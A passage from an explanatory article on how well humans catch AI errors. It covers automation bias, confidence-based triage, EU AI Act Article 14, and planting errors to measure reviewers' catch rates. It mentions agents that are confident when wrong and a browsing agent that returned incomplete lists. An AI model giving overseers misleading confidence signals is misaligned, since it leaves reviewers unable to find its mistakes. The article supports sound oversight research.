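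After adjusting for author, month and size, He and colleagues found that AI-written code was as likely as other code to get a human review and took about 20% longer to get through one. But review became thinner for both kinds of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public code from 224 organisations, where human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-assisted and other changes.

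If the clinic network used its AI to accept twice as many requests without hiring reviewers, its reviewers could give each request only half as much attention. A catch rate measured before the expansion would no longer apply.

### Where review works

Defenders of human review can cite a lung pathology trial with a much better result. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists saw 5,264 AI predictions, of which 120 were wrong. Only 12 cases met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. This shows that good advice can come with little automation bias, though it doesn't mean that the pathologists caught the other 108 errors, since they may have got some of those cases wrong without AI too.

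Review is most useful when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The review article *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify. If the renewal AI warns that a patient's kidney function is too low for a drug, a doctor can compare the test result with the limit in seconds. If it reports no hazards, the doctor has to read the whole record to be sure. Human reviewers can therefore correct the AI's false alarms quickly, but finding the hazards it missed takes as much work as doing the task without it.

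*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty in user studies at Microsoft Research. Participants used a web-browsing agent to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. Half of the ten completed attempts were wrong, mostly because the agent hadn't scrolled to the section with the appetisers. A missing recipe is easy to overlook, even for someone who checks that every listed one contains tuna. The researchers then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

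Review also works better when the AI can flag the cases it is unsure about. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested ways of dividing fact-checking between people and an AI. The best policy used the AI's answer when its confidence was high and gave people the remaining cases along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost no further benefit.

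Suppose the renewal AI marked a tenth of its approvals as doubtful, and that tenth included 19 of its 20 misses. Reviewing only the doubtful approvals would cost about $120,000 a year instead of $1.2 million. If reviewers caught 95% of the 19, about two misses would remain, and the network would meet its 0.2% limit. Reviewers would also see a real hazard about once in 500 requests instead of once in 5,000, which should help them stay alert.

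Using an AI's confidence to decide which work people review fails if the AI is confident when it is wrong, as some agents often are. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, two systems were within 0.3 percentage points of each other in accuracy, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability. This may be because the second system gave better signs of which answers were wrong.

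Reviewers don't have to catch every error in advance if mistakes become obvious and someone can undo them. If a change breaks a web page, a developer can reverse it within minutes, but a missed kidney problem may stay hidden until a drug has harmed the patient.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

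- understand its capacities and limits and watch for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislation can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. If two people each caught 65% of errors and worked independently, together they would catch about 88%, but they may well tend to miss the same errors.

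Article 14 doesn't set a catch rate or require anyone to measure one. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it remains difficult to define when oversight is effective. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law's focus on providers, because automation bias also depends on a system's design and the context in which people use it. The provider can explain the bias to the clinic network's reviewers, but the network decides how many requests they have to read in an hour. The Pakistani trial also suggests that awareness may not be enough, since its physicians had been trained to evaluate AI output critically.

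Like the Act's accuracy duties, these requirements won't apply before December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

### Measuring the catch rate

Planting errors can motivate reviewers and also measure how reliably they catch mistakes. The clinic network could mix hazards its AI had missed into the reviewers' normal work, with the AI's approval attached, and count how many the reviewers caught. It would need to intercept any they missed before the pharmacy filled the prescription. If reviewers caught all of 29 planted hazards, the network could claim with 95% confidence that they catch more than 90% of such hazards.

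The planted errors should be as rare as the real ones, because a test with many errors keeps people alert. At one error in 5,000 requests, the network would need about 17 months to plant 29 errors, but 500 networks pooling their results could reach that number in just over a day. They could also vary how many requests each reviewer handles and how often errors appear. That would show whether reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves. The incentive model predicts this, but experiments have barely tested it at realistic error rates.

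If reviewers still caught 90% of the AI's misses under those conditions, the AI could miss 2% of hazardous requests and the two together would meet the 0.2% limit. If reviewers caught only 35%, the AI could miss no more than about 0.3%.
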